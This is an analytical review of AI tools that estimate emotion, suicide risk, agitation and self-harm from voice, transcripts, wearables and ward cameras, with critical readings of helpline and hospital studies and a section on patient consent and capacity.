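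Voice classifiers also struggle to distinguish suicide risk from depression. Both can make speech slower and flatter, and some of the classifiers in the review were right only about 60% of the time when they had to tell suicidal people from depressed people who weren't suicidal. Helplines need to make this distinction because many of their callers are depressed. Simple facts that a counsellor can ask about, such as previous suicide attempts and access to firearms, can help much more than the voice. Adding such information raised accuracy from 66.2% to 94.4% in a study by Amiriparian and colleagues, though the study included only 20 people.

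One helpline result in the review looks far better than the rest. In *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers*, Iyer, Nedeljkovic and Meyer (2022) analyzed 281 Australian calls. Their model reached an area under the curve of 0.985, meaning it would score a randomly chosen high-risk example above a randomly chosen low-risk one 98.5% of the time. Earlier studies in the review had reached between 0.62 and 0.78.

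Iyer and colleagues cut the calls into 40-millisecond segments, shorter than most syllables, so a ten-minute call contains 15,000 of them. If segments from one call appeared in both the training and test data, the model could have scored well by recognizing the caller or the phone line. Fifteen of the calls came from an emergency service rather than a counselling line. If most of those callers were at imminent risk, the model could also have scored well by recognizing the sound of the emergency recordings. Su and colleagues point out that the model was never tested on a separate set of calls and say the result needs further validation. Their own figure of 0.75 is a more believable estimate of how well a model can judge risk from sound alone.

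### Writing the tone into the transcript

In *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs*, Chiba, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave software the words spoken in calls as well as the sound. They used 154 calls to a Chinese hotline, about 100 hours of audio. Two experts had rated each call as no crisis (55), low crisis (42) or medium-to-high crisis (57).

Their system first transcribes the call. An audio language model then checks the audio for signs such as sobbing, sighing or a trembling voice and adds them to the transcript in brackets. In one example, a caller talks about being forced to leave a school dormitory, and the added note describes a trembling voice, sobbing and low volume, and labels the emotions as sadness and anxiety. A text model that the researchers trained on other calls then assigns the annotated transcript to one of the three crisis levels.

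The table compares this system with several alternatives. Macro F1 here averages over the three levels, and random guessing would score about 0.33.

| System | What it received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier | Acoustic features | 0.471 |
| Audio language model, trained on hotline calls | Recording | 0.551 |
| Text model, trained on hotline calls | Transcript | 0.761 |
| Text model, trained on hotline calls | Transcript with vocal cues | 0.802 |
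| Larger text model, not trained on hotline calls | Transcript with vocal cues | 0.371 |

The words were much more useful than the vocal cues for judging risk. A transcript with no information about tone scored 0.761, compared with 0.471 for acoustic features alone. Adding vocal cues to the transcript raised the score by 0.041 and accuracy from 0.764 to 0.805, which is about six more correct calls out of 154. The gain could be due to chance, because scores varied between the five rounds of testing, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.09.

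Some of the gain may also come from the callers' words, because the audio model that wrote the cues processed speech content as well as tone. A note that someone sounds sad and helpless may partly summarize a sad story. When Chiba and colleagues replaced the written cues with the output of emotion2vec, a model built for recognizing emotion in speech, the score was 0.760, no better than with the transcript alone. They suspect they had too few calls to train the connection between the two models properly.

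These results do not show that tone carries little information. The audio language model had both the words and the tone, yet it scored well below the text model, which had only a transcript, so it must have left much of the information unused. The 0.471 comes from one fairly simple classifier, and a trained listener may be able to do much better from tone alone.

The text model may also have used the operator's words. Chiba and colleagues removed the operator's voice for the acoustic test but describe the text model's input as the hotline dialogue, which suggests that it included the operator's side. A worried operator asks different questions, such as whether the caller is alone or has pills in the house. A model could learn to recognize the operator's concern from these questions, which would raise its score without giving the operator any new information.

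### Scoring a call after it has ended

Chiba and colleagues scored whole calls from recordings. They cut each call into five-minute pieces, had the model rate each piece, and gave the call the rating most pieces received. Training on these pieces helped more than the vocal cues did, since the score fell to 0.702 without it.

A majority vote would be dangerous during a live call, though it is a sensible way to reproduce an expert's rating of a finished one. The average call lasted about 40 minutes, or eight pieces. If a caller talked about problems at work for half an hour and then revealed a plan to die that night, six pieces would be rated as no crisis and two as a serious crisis, so the majority vote would be no crisis. A live system would have to react to the first alarming piece, which would cause more false alarms.

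The researchers don't report how well the model does from only the first five or ten minutes of a call, which an operator would need to know. The experts rated only whole calls, so a fair test of early warnings would need new labels recording when the danger first became clear.

The macro F1 also doesn't show how many of the most serious calls the model missed. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026), one model flagged no high-risk calls and had a macro F1 of 41 out of 100. Another, on the separate task of detecting milder suicidal thoughts, flagged every call and scored 34. The scores were similar even though the models failed in opposite ways, and neither model would be useful as an alarm.

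### Why the words win

In the largest of these comparisons between words and tone, tone contributed even less. Rao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models*, used 1,057 calls to a hotline in Hangzhou, about half of them high-risk. They tested their models on calls from 2023, the later of the two years they had collected. The best model they trained on transcripts identified high-risk calls with an F1 of 80.5 out of 100. Models that used only audio did worse on every task. A combined model that learned how much weight to give each source gave almost all of it to the text, and adding audio did not significantly improve the results.

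Rao and colleagues say this is because nearly everyone who calls a crisis line sounds distressed, so a distressed tone can't single out the callers in most danger. That is plausible, but their data give some reason for doubt, because operators recorded a normal mood for 509 of the 531 callers in the comparison group. People can sound upset without being depressed, but if most of these callers sounded much like the high-risk ones, it is surprising that operators rated nearly all of them as normal. The result may be partly due to the audio models, which were built or adapted for speech recognition and so learn to identify a word however someone says it.

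A simpler explanation is how the hotline labels callers. It defines a high-risk caller as someone who has suicidal thoughts and either a specific plan or enough other risk factors. Operators learn these things mainly by asking, and the callers' answers are in the transcript, so a test that uses this definition will favour software that reads the answers.

It also leaves the software little to add. Across all 1,057 calls, the operator's record of whether the caller had suicidal thoughts was enough on its own to sort 87% into the right group. GPT-4o, the best language model in the study, was right on about 83% of its test calls. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still be inferring something the operator had already asked about.

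Tone could be more useful when a caller hides the truth. Suppose a caller says in a strained voice that they have no suicide plan, the operator believes them, and the caller attempts suicide the next day. The hotline's records would list the call as low-risk. If software correctly detected the danger from the strain in the caller's voice, a test based on those records would count a false alarm. Tests that take their labels from what callers admit therefore can't show whether tone reveals hidden risk.

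The researchers also asked GPT to explain the predictions, and two experts rated the explanations. The experts found them clear even when the prediction was wrong, though the reasoning was weaker in those cases. The model sometimes took a collection of negative words as evidence of suicide risk. An operator in a hurry could easily mistake a well-written explanation for a correct one.

### A helpline that kept its recordings

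Ma and colleagues analyzed only the transcripts of 383 calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line, each lasting five to ten minutes. Software at the helpline transcribed the calls and removed names before the text went to the researchers, so the recordings stayed on site. This protects callers better than sharing audio, because a voice can identify someone even after the names are removed.

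The researchers counted a call as high-risk if the operator had recorded that the caller had thought of a method, intended to act or had a plan. The best model for Arabic found 12 of 18 such calls and raised 3 false alarms among the other 42. The researchers also translated the transcripts into English, and the best English model found 16 of the 18 with 6 false alarms. The translated text was clearly still good enough to be useful, but there were too few calls to show that translation helps.

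The best models distinguished high-risk calls more accurately than calls with milder suicidal thoughts. People who have a method in mind tend to describe it directly, while a vague wish to be dead sounds much like general unhappiness. The models do best on the direct statements, which matter most, but operators are also least likely to miss them.

As with the other hotline studies, the test calls were not a representative sample of incoming calls. Only 545 of 987 transcripts matched a service record, and the researchers left out calls longer than ten minutes. Chiba and colleagues found that callers in crisis tended to stay on the line longer, so a ten-minute limit could exclude some of the people in most danger.

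### What happened to the callers

Most of these tests compared the software's results with an expert's or operator's rating of risk. These ratings have some value, because callers rated as high-risk are more likely than others to engage in suicidal behaviour later. But only following up with callers can show whether the software detects danger, and a few studies from Chinese hotlines have tried this.

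Wang, Li and colleagues came closest to testing emotion recognition itself in *Deep Learning-Based Feature Fusion for Emotion Analysis and Suicide Risk Differentiation* (2025). Three experts labelled more than 20,000 short clips from 105 callers by emotion, and the team trained a model on them. The model separated negative speech from other speech with an F1 of 79.1 and an accuracy of 75.2%. A plain wav2vec 2.0 model was slightly more accurate, at 77.0%, but had a lower F1 because it detected less of the negative speech.

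The researchers then ran their model on calls from 46 other people whom the hotline had followed for a year. Of these, 22 had shown suicidal behaviour in that time and 24 had not.

| Measure over the whole call | Later suicidal behaviour | None | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of negative segments | 37 | 30 | 0.38 |
| Average change in emotion score between segments | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

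Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 46 people, the study could easily have missed a real one. Wang and colleagues suggest that changes in emotion could become a new marker of suicide risk, and this remains possible. The model recognized negative emotion fairly well, but its results didn't clearly show who would later be in danger. A helpline shouldn't assume that a model that recognizes negative emotion can also identify callers at risk.

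Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Subsequent Suicidal Acts*, had much more data, from 8,838 callers followed for 12 months, 8.4% of whom showed suicidal behaviour. Their audio model predicted this behaviour with an F1 of 71.2, compared with 68.8 for the risk scale that operators fill in. The researchers tested both methods on a set in which half the callers had shown suicidal behaviour during follow-up, where flagging everybody would give an F1 of 66.7. By this measure, both methods were only a little better than treating every caller as high-risk. Among ordinary callers, a much smaller share of the people they flagged would be true cases.

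In *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (2024), a language model combined with the operators' scale reached an F1 of 76.5, compared with about 49 for the scale alone. The test included only 46 callers, and the operators' scale had scored 20 points higher in Song and colleagues' study, so the large gap may be due as much to an unusually low score for the scale as to a good one for the model.

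### Prototypes for live calls

Research has barely begun to move from recordings to live calls. Gökkaya, Mioch and Todorova (2026), in *AI-Enabled Real-Time Emotion Recognition in Addiction Helplines Using SenseVoice-S*, built a prototype for helpline staff who talk to relatives of people with addictions. It divides the caller's speech into segments and labels emotions such as sadness, fear, anger and disgust during the call. An earlier poster about the project, *Real-Time AI-Based Support System for Identifying Emotional Distress in Family Members*, reports that these staff often have no psychological training. They may therefore gain more from a prompt than an experienced crisis counsellor would.

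Gökkaya and colleagues tested the prototype on the acted speech in CREMA-D and in a small user study. They report moderate accuracy and conclude that the approach is technically feasible. Because the CREMA-D speech was acted, the benchmark result is weak evidence of how well the prototype would work with a mother trying not to cry on the phone.

Alaa Nfissi, a doctoral student at Concordia University in Montreal, also hopes to give crisis counsellors a live display of the caller's emotions. According to New Atlas' *AI voice analysis gives suicide hotline workers an emotional dashboard*, Nfissi's model recognized between 72% and 82% of the clips for each of four emotions in a mixture of real hotline calls and acted recordings. On the real calls alone, it recognized all the clips that expressed anger, but anger was rare in those calls, so this score may rest on very few examples. Nfissi added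 the acted recordings partly to supply more anger and fear, so the model could learn to associate clean studio sound with those emotions.

Before using such software, a helpline should test it on every call as it arrives, including short, unclear and very long ones, as Ma and colleagues recommend. They also want staff to know in advance how many extra reviews to expect, which can be roughly estimated from Rao and colleagues' results. In a simulation of the real mix of calls at their hotline, where about 1.5% are high-risk, their transcript model still caught 79% of the high-risk calls and classified 79% of all calls correctly. In 10,000 calls, it would flag about 118 of the 150 high-risk callers and about 2,100 others. If a supervisor spent five minutes on each flagged call, the reviews would take about 185 hours.

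Those hours are worthwhile only if the operators had misjudged enough of the flagged callers. Rao and colleagues' data can't be used to count those misjudgements, because the labels came from the operators' own records. The operators had already identified all 118 high-risk callers, and any flagged caller they had wrongly rated as low-risk would be among the 2,100 "false alarms". A helpline could check for such mistakes by having experienced supervisors listen to a mix of flagged and unflagged calls that operators had rated low-risk, without telling them which were flagged. If the supervisors found clearly more missed danger in the flagged calls, the software would be detecting risk that the operators had missed.

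## Detecting agitation and self-harm on hospital wards

On psychiatric and dementia wards, staff are usually nearby but can't watch every patient all the time. Ndebele and colleagues (2023), in *Non-contact monitoring to support care in acute inpatient mental health*, report that staff usually check most patients every 15 minutes or every hour, and continuously watch only those at high risk. Monitoring systems on wards are designed to cover the gaps between checks, and many do this without estimating emotion.

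| Signal | What the software measures | Usual output | Is it emotion recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Loudness, pitch, strain | Possible aggression | Yes, in a crude form |
| Face | Facial movements | An emotion or a distress score | Yes |
| Body movement | Positions of the joints, speed, repetition | Agitation, or an act such as hitting | Only if it infers a mental state from the movement |
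| Wristband | Pulse, sweating, skin temperature, movement | Agitation | Partly, since these signals reflect arousal but also heat and exercise |
| Room camera | Location, time spent there, pulse, breathing | A long stay in the bathroom, for example | No |

Agitation is easier to label than a feeling because an observer can see whether a patient paced, shouted or threw something. But a frightened patient who lies still doesn't count as agitated.

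Few ward systems analyse faces, partly for privacy and partly because the camera is too far away. If an image 1,920 pixels wide covers five metres of a room, a face 15 centimetres wide is about 58 pixels wide in the image, whereas the smartphone study of 16 emotions used face images 224 pixels wide.

Some researchers try to infer a patient's mental state from movement alone. In *보호 병동 정신 건강 평가를 위한 CCTV 기반 행동 지표 분석 시스템*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe a CCTV system for locked wards that measures how far patients walk, how much of the ward they use, and how long they spend alone or with others. They found correlations between these measures and scales of suicide risk and behaviour, and propose using the measures to detect depression and anxiety. But a patient may also spend the day alone because of a sedative or a noisy day room, so a nurse would still have to ask why.

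### Listening for aggression

Some companies sell microphones that raise an alarm when somebody sounds aggressive. The best-known software comes from the Dutch firm Sound Intelligence and analyses how a voice sounds, not the words. But loud, strained speech isn't always aggressive. On a ward, it could come from a patient who is hard of hearing, a television or a nurse calling for help.

The best independent evidence comes from schools. For ProPublica's *Aggression Detectors* (2019), the journalists Jack Gillum and Jeff Kao ran live tests with student volunteers on a device that used this software. One student's piercing screams in a library did not set it off, but another student's coughing fit did. No independent study appears to have measured how often such a device misses aggression or raises false alarms on a psychiatric ward.

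A hospital could test whether microphones help staff detect agitation by recording the alarms for a few months without sounding them, then comparing them with what staff saw and heard. It should count incidents that happened out of earshot separately, because staff in the same corridor will hear shouting without a microphone. The device is most likely to help a nurse who is alone with a patient behind a closed door. It would miss anyone who threatens quietly or hits without warning.

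### A dementia pilot with ten patients

Badawi and colleagues used a wristband and ward cameras to detect agitation in ten inpatients with dementia at a mental health centre in Ontario. The patients wore the wristband for one to three days at a time. Their faces were blurred in the footage, and software reduced each body to a set of points and measured the distances and angles between them. The distance between torso and feet, for instance, can reveal a kick. A nurse noted each episode of agitation, and the footage showed exactly when it started and ended.

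The pilot's most striking result, 98.67% accuracy using the wristband, came from a model trained and tested on one patient, an 83-year-old woman. Across the ten patients, each with their own model, accuracy was between 90% and 99%. These scores are less impressive given that each patient had 20 to 32 minutes labelled as agitated and 560 to 581 labelled as calm. A program that always answered "calm" would be right about 95% to 97% of the time, and four of the ten models scored below 95%.

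The models found most of the agitation, with a recall of 96% to 99%, but false alarms could be a nuisance. For one patient, accuracy was 90% and recall 96%. With 25 agitated minutes and 570 calm ones, that would mean 24 correct alarms and about 58 false ones, so only 29% of the flagged minutes would involve agitation.

Even these results probably overstate the system's performance, because the researchers put a random 70% of each patient's data into training and the other 30% into the test. A 23-minute episode was therefore split between the two. For any test minute in the middle of the episode, there was a 91% chance that at least one adjacent minute was in the training data. Skin temperature, the most useful signal for one patient, changes slowly, so a model could do well by matching test minutes to training minutes from the same afternoon.

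The video test had the same problem, but worse. The researchers cut the video into 30-second windows, each starting one second after the last, then split the windows at random between training and test sets. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 seconds, so almost every test window had a near-copy in the training data.

Some of the reported numbers are also hard to explain. The recall for the 83-year-old was 99.76%. Missing only 0.24% of agitated examples requires a test with at least 400 or so of them, but no patient had more than 32 agitated minutes. Unless the figure averages many repeated tests, the test data must have included overlapping or duplicated examples. Badawi and colleagues mention "up-sampling", which means adding copies or imitations of the rarer kind of example. If they did this before splitting the data, versions of the same minute could have ended up in both the training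 and test data.

One of the video models has a reported accuracy of 94% and F1 of 0.98, which is impossible on a single yes-or-no test. At 94% accuracy, F1 can't exceed 2 × 0.94 / (1 + 0.94), or 0.97, even if every clip shows agitation. Either one figure is wrong or the two come from different data.

#### Would it work on an eleventh patient?

The pilot doesn't show whether the models would work on new patients, because the researchers tested each model only on patients whose data it had trained on. When they pooled all ten patients, one kind of model reached 99% and another 85%. A fair test would train a model on nine patients, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until each patient had been left out once. In research on acted speech, accuracy fell in every comparison when models were tested on new speakers, sometimes by more than half.

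Performance may well fall here too, because the most informative signal varied between patients. It was sweating in one, movement in another and skin temperature in a third. Badawi and colleagues take this as a reason to build a model for each patient, which is sensible, but each model needs recordings of that patient's own agitation. A newly admitted patient would have to become agitated several times, with a nurse taking notes, before the system could help. The sample is also small. Even if a system worked on all ten people, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar patients it would work on would extend down to about 69%.

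The six-minute warning is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. The researchers already knew when each episode had begun when they looked back through the signals, found an earlier change and labelled it "preagitation" by hand. In one patient, the pulse rose from its usual 55 to 80 beats per minute to between 90 and 110, which walking to lunch could also cause. To know whether the change is a useful warning, the researchers would have to count how often it happened without agitation afterwards. Each patient had about six episodes in roughly ten hours of labelled data. If a similar change also happened once an hour for harmless reasons, there would be ten false warnings for every six real ones.

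Still, a reliable warning of even two minutes would be useful, because a nurse could turn off a loud television or take the patient to the toilet. Badawi and colleagues describe a live version of their system but list automatic prediction and notification as future work. In the live version, a psychiatrist would review each episode that the video software detected and add the confirmed ones to the training data. The new data would leave out episodes the software missed, unless somebody also checked the footage in which it had detected nothing.

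### Recognizing self-harm on video

Detecting self-harm is a more specific task than detecting agitation because the software has to recognize an act, which is often small and which the patient may be hiding. In *Benchmarking action recognition models for self-harm detection in studio and real-world datasets*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 1,120 acted videos and 118 real ones from secure psychiatric wards.

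In all the acted videos, hired actors pretended to cut their wrists, forearms or thighs in front of four cameras placed to leave no blind spots, according to Ham, Lee and colleagues in *Studio Dataset for Self-harm Detection*. The real videos include other behaviour, such as picking and scratching, and the patient's body or bedding often hides the movement.

The best model, VideoMAEv2, had an F1 of 0.65 on actors who were not in its training data and 0.61 on the ward videos. The 0.04 gap could easily be chance with 118 videos, though Lee and colleagues emphasize it and attribute it to the variety of real behaviour and to hidden movements. The bigger problem is that the model did poorly on the actors, who were performing the one behaviour it had trained on in full view of the camera.

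An F1 of 0.61 could mean that the model catches 61% of cases and 61% of its alarms are real, or that it catches 90% of cases and only 46% of its alarms are real. In either case, the share of real alarms would be far lower on a working ward, where nearly all the footage shows someone sleeping, reading or walking about. If half of the test videos showed self-harm, flagging every video would have scored higher than the model did.

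The acted training videos also show only cutting, although Ndebele and colleagues cite research showing that about three-quarters of patients who die by suicide on psychiatric wards use a ligature. A hospital shouldn't assume that a model trained on these videos would detect anything other than cutting.

Processing speed is less of an obstacle. *Continual Learning Based Personalized Abnormal Behavior Recognition Alarm System* describes a live alarm for psychiatric wards that identifies the patient and the type of behaviour, with an average processing time of 0.95 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. But developers lack labelled footage of real patients. *TRACER* (2026), a study of intensive care at Stanford Hospital, shows how much work labelling takes. Its cameras recorded about 60,000 hours of video of 280 patients. To test how well software recognized 15 basic actions, one person labelled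 397 one-minute clips, about 1/9,000 of the footage, and a second person checked them.

### Oxevision: a camera that tracks position and pulse

Oxevision, the ward camera with the most outcome research, is an infrared camera in a sealed unit on the bedroom wall. It isn't designed to recognize emotion or self-harm. Its maker, Oxehealth, renamed itself LIO in 2025, according to HLTH's *LIO Unveils Comprehensive Platform for Inpatient Mental Health Care* (2025). About half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run these services, have used the system, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

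The software tracks where the patient is and for how long. It alerts staff when a patient stays in the en-suite bathroom for several minutes, when someone stays in a doorway for a long time, or when more than one person is in the room. It also shows changes in a patient's habits, such as spending more time in the bedroom. Staff can measure the patient's pulse and breathing from outside the room while seeing up to 15 seconds of clear video. After an alert, they see only blurred video.

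None of these functions estimates how the patient feels, so staff have to judge distress themselves. A patient washing their hair can set off the bathroom alert, and no alert goes off when a patient cries quietly on the bed. Ndebele and colleagues describe a case in which nurses were uneasy about a patient they had just checked on, so they used the pulse measurement as a reason to look again. They saw on screen that the patient was tying something and went in.

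#### The before-and-after study

Ndebele and colleagues compared two wards that installed Oxevision with two similar wards that didn't, all run by the same trust. They counted self-harm incidents in bedrooms and en-suite bathrooms during 2018, before the cameras, and 2019, when the cameras were in use. Two of the four researchers worked for Oxehealth, as disclosed in the paper.

| Incidents per 1,000 occupied bed days | 2018 | 2019 | Change |
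|---|---|---|---|
| All self-harm, camera wards | 8.89 | 6.94 | −22% |
| All self-harm, comparison wards | 9.07 | 12.63 | +39% |
| Ligatures in bathrooms, camera wards | 1.41 | 0.48 | −66% |
| Ligatures in bathrooms, comparison wards | 1.77 | 1.86 | +5% |

The study's main result is a 44% relative reduction in self-harm on the wards with cameras. From 2018 to 2019, the rate fell by 22% on those wards and rose by 39% on the comparison wards. The researchers divided the 2019-to-2018 ratio for the camera wards (0.78) by the ratio for the comparison wards (1.39), which gives 0.56, or a 44% reduction. This reduction was statistically significant, but the 22% fall on the camera wards was not, so much of the result depends on the increase in self-harm on the wards without cameras.

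This comparison is reasonable if incidents would otherwise have risen on the camera wards too. Two wards in each group are too few to be confident of that. At full occupancy, the rise on the comparison wards is about 50 extra incidents a year, and a few patients who self-harm often could account for most of them.

The bathroom figures are more persuasive. The rate of ligature incidents there fell by two-thirds on the camera wards and hardly changed on the others, as one would expect if bathroom alerts worked. But this was one of several comparisons, and the counts are small, equivalent at full occupancy to a fall from about 22 incidents to 7. The cameras were off for the quarter to a third of patients who had not consented, so if the system works, these figures may understate its effect.

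#### The retracted study and the reviews

A larger study seemed to confirm the result, but the journal retracted the paper because the researchers all worked for Oxehealth and had not declared this as a conflict of interest. *Reduced self-harm on acute mental health wards* (Kekic, Rose and colleagues, 2024) covered 12 camera wards at five trusts. It reported a 38.9% fall in self-harm in bedrooms in the combined data from the four trusts that had comparison wards.

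The Mental Elf's *The enforced use of cameras in patients' bedrooms* describes weaknesses in the study beyond the undeclared conflict, which doesn't itself make the numbers wrong. Changes on the camera wards ranged from a 53% fall to a 58% rise, and no single ward's result was statistically significant. Without one trust whose starting rate was unusually low, the combined result was not significant either. The researchers left out 15 "outliers", but in a study of self-harm these are likely to be the patients who harm themselves most, and a hospital still has to care for them. The method of combining the trusts' results also assumed that the cameras had the same true effect in each trust, which is hard to believe when the results differed so much.

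The larger study's four trusts included the one in Ndebele and colleagues' study, so its evidence was only partly new. The Care Quality Commission, England's health and care regulator, also commissioned an evidence review from the research company SQW. *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025) summarizes 68 documents and 11 interviews and finds limited evidence that such cameras reduce self-harm. Most of that evidence came from one study with reductions of 44% and 48%, which are Ndebele and colleagues' figures for all self-harm and for ligatures. Much of the support across the three publications therefore comes from the same two wards, which have 42 beds in total. The review also includes some patients' accounts suggesting that the cameras could increase the risk of self-harm or change the form it took.

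Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024), a group of university researchers, independently reached a similar conclusion in *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a review of 32 studies of surveillance on mental health wards. Nine of the studies were about cameras like Oxevision, and half of the 32 were of low quality. The researchers found little evidence that any of the technologies reduced self-harm or aggression, according to King's College London's *Little evidence to support increasing use of surveillance technology* (2024). Few of the studies had measured those outcomes, so the review doesn't show that the technologies don't work.

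The claim that the cameras save money has also lost support. In July 2026, *PLOS Digital Health* retracted an economic study of Oxevision. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the economic model used results from five before-and-after studies that Oxehealth had analysed, and the economic study's authors did not have access to all the underlying data.

Critics argue that the cameras can also do harm. Campaigners told the Lampard Inquiry, which is investigating the deaths of mental health patients in Essex, that staff had relied on Oxevision instead of checking on patients in person, and some patients had died as a result. In October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families asked the inquiry to recommend suspending the system, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*. The company says the system has helped staff respond to incidents.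 It may have both helped and harmed, on different wards or even on the same one. There is a separate dispute over whether patients had really consented to the cameras.

Trusts could have settled much of this while they were installing the system. Few hospitals can fit cameras on every ward at once, so trusts could have chosen the order at random and compared wards that had cameras with wards still waiting for them. Such a trial would need to count self-harm everywhere on the ward, because patients who know about a bedroom camera may harm themselves elsewhere. It would also need to record how often staff visited patients in person, since the campaigners' main complaint is that the cameras replaced those visits.

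## Whether patients can give and withdraw consent

Consent to monitoring is valid if the patient has the relevant information, understands it, has the mental capacity to decide, chooses freely and can change their mind later. A short conversation is usually enough to meet these conditions for an ordinary video recording. Emotion recognition makes each of them harder to meet, because the patient has to agree to inferences the software hasn't made yet.

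### Agreeing to a recording and agreeing to an inference

Suppose a patient has had a bad week, doesn't want to discuss it today, and says "I'm fine" in a flat voice. If the patient has agreed only to a recording, the clinic has their words and the sound of their voice. If software turns that recording into a distress score, the clinic also has an estimate of something the patient decided to keep private. People have much less control over their pitch and pauses than over their words.

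Mental health providers increasingly use AI to record conversations, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). A clinic that records sessions to help write notes could later run emotion recognition on the same files without installing a new camera or microphone. Noimann-Zander wants providers to govern psychological inferences as carefully as the raw data behind them. For consent, that would mean asking patients separately whether the clinic may record the session and whether software may estimate their emotions from it.

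Clinics have more reason to ask permission for emotion recognition software than for the judgments therapists have always made from patients' faces and voices. The software can produce an inference every few seconds, store it, and send it to people who were never in the room. Therapists' hunches are tentative, patients can correct them immediately, and therapists soon forget most of them. A display that deleted its scores at the end of each session would be closer to a hunch, and patients would have less to worry about when agreeing to it.

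Patients' consent would still be necessary if emotion recognition became more accurate, because an accurate system reveals feelings they have withheld. A patient might reasonably accept that risk but not the risk that an inaccurate system will attribute to them feelings they never had, or the reverse.

### What the patient needs to know

To give consent, patients need to know what the software estimates, who sees the result, what staff do about it, how long the clinic keeps it and how often it is wrong. They don't need to understand neural networks, just as they don't need to understand pharmacology to take a drug.

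Many patients would respond differently to the same error rate depending on how a clinic expresses it. The software in the earlier invented example could be described as "90% accurate" or as having "a 7 in 10 chance of wrongly flagging you at least once in 12 sessions".

Often the developer hasn't tested the software on enough people with the patient's diagnosis, medication or accent. An honest clinician would then have to tell the patient that nobody knows how well it works for people like them. The patient can still agree, but doing so is closer to joining an experiment than to accepting an established treatment.

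An accurate description of what a camera can see may also leave out what the system infers. Wilkinson (2026), in *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*, describes an NHS leaflet which explains that Oxevision, the infrared bedroom camera, cannot see into the bathroom. But the system can alert staff when a patient has been in there for a long time. A patient who knew only that the camera cannot see into the bathroom would not expect a nurse to come and check on them there.

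Staff can check understanding by asking the patient to explain in their own words what the score means and what will happen if it rises. A patient who says the clinic is recording the session to write notes has not yet consented to emotion recognition.

### Saying no to the therapist who asks

Patients depend on the therapist who asks for their consent. Someone who has waited months for treatment may agree because they don't want to seem difficult or risk losing their place. They may also worry that the therapist will take a refusal as a symptom or a sign that they have something to hide.

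A therapist can't remove this pressure by saying "it's up to you". It would help if another member of staff asked for consent, if the system stayed off until the patient said yes, and if nobody asked for a reason. The alternative also has to be acceptable. In an easy-read leaflet, Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust (2025) tells patients they can choose between an Oxevision check and a member of staff coming into the bedroom. This is a real choice, though patients who refuse the camera may be woken by checks at night.

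### Records, reuse and other people

If a clinic automatically entered each alarm from that example in the patient's file as "possible suicide risk", 86% of the entries would be wrong. A doctor reading the file two years later could not tell which entries were wrong. Patients can often correct a wrong date or prescription by showing a document, but they would find it hard to prove that they weren't distressed on a particular afternoon. A clinic should therefore label each stored score as a software estimate, record what the patient said about it, and avoid filing alarms that the therapist judged false.

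Developers have good reason to want patients' recordings, since models trained on actors often do poorly on real speech. But a patient may want help from the software without wanting to help train it, so patients should be asked about training separately. Under NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, hospitals should use a patient's data only for that patient's care unless there is informed consent for another use or another lawful basis, such as a court order. Because of these exceptions, a clinic can't guarantee that nobody else will ever see a patient's recordings.

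An insurer that pays for therapy might also treat falling distress scores as evidence that the patient has recovered and no longer needs it. But the scores could fall because worsening depression has made the patient's face and voice less expressive. Patients can't weigh this risk unless the clinic tells them whether an insurer could obtain the scores.

Other people may appear in the recording, such as a partner who joins a session, an interpreter, or a child who walks into a video call. The patient can't consent for another adult. If the software mixes up the speakers, it could also put a partner's anger into the patient's record. The simplest solution is to pause the analysis whenever someone else joins, unless that person has agreed to be analyzed.

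These uses affect how much a patient can take back when they withdraw consent.

| What the patient wants to undo | Whether the clinic can do it |
|---|---|
| Future analysis | Yes, immediately |
| Stored recordings and scores | Yes, if the clinic and the developer can find every copy |
| Entries in the clinical record | Sometimes only by adding a correction, because clinics have to keep records |
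| The recording's influence on a trained model | Reliably only by retraining the model without it, which can be expensive |
| What the therapist concluded from the scores | No |

Patients should see these limits before they agree. "You can withdraw at any time" is misleading if it covers only future sessions.

### Capacity, detention and emergencies

People have the capacity to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it and communicate a choice. Capacity can change within a day, and a patient may be able to make one decision but not another. NHS England wants staff to assess capacity at the time of the decision and reassess it if the patient's condition changes. If a patient regains capacity while the technology is in use, staff must ask for consent to continue.

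When a patient lacks capacity, NHS England tells staff to seek consent from someone with parental responsibility or a valid power of attorney, or from a court-appointed deputy. If there is no such person, staff should decide what is in the patient's best interests, involving family, carers or an advocate.

Capacity is especially hard to judge when a patient fears being watched. If the hospital has put a camera in the bedroom, a patient who refuses it because "people are spying on me" is partly correct, though staff might think the patient is too unwell to decide. Staff need to find out whether the patient understands what the camera does and can weigh its risks and benefits, without treating disagreement as evidence of incapacity.

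Many patients who are legally detained in hospital can still make decisions about their care. English guidance on their consent varies in strictness. NHS England says staff should always seek consent from patients with capacity, including in secure services, where detention is common. *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, a 2025 guide from the health and care regulator, the CQC, tells its inspectors to check that staff follow the Mental Health Act's code of practice and consider detained patients' views. For other patients, inspectors look for consent or a best-interests assessment. Considering a patient's views is a weaker duty than seeking consent, since staff can consider a refusal and still leave the camera on.

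In an emergency, clinicians can do what is immediately necessary to protect a patient who can't make their own decisions. That could include using a camera to check a heavily sedated patient's breathing. Emotion recognition is much harder to justify on these grounds, because nobody has shown that it prevents harm. The justification also ends with the emergency, often within hours, so it doesn't cover a camera that can stay on for months.

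### Deciding in advance

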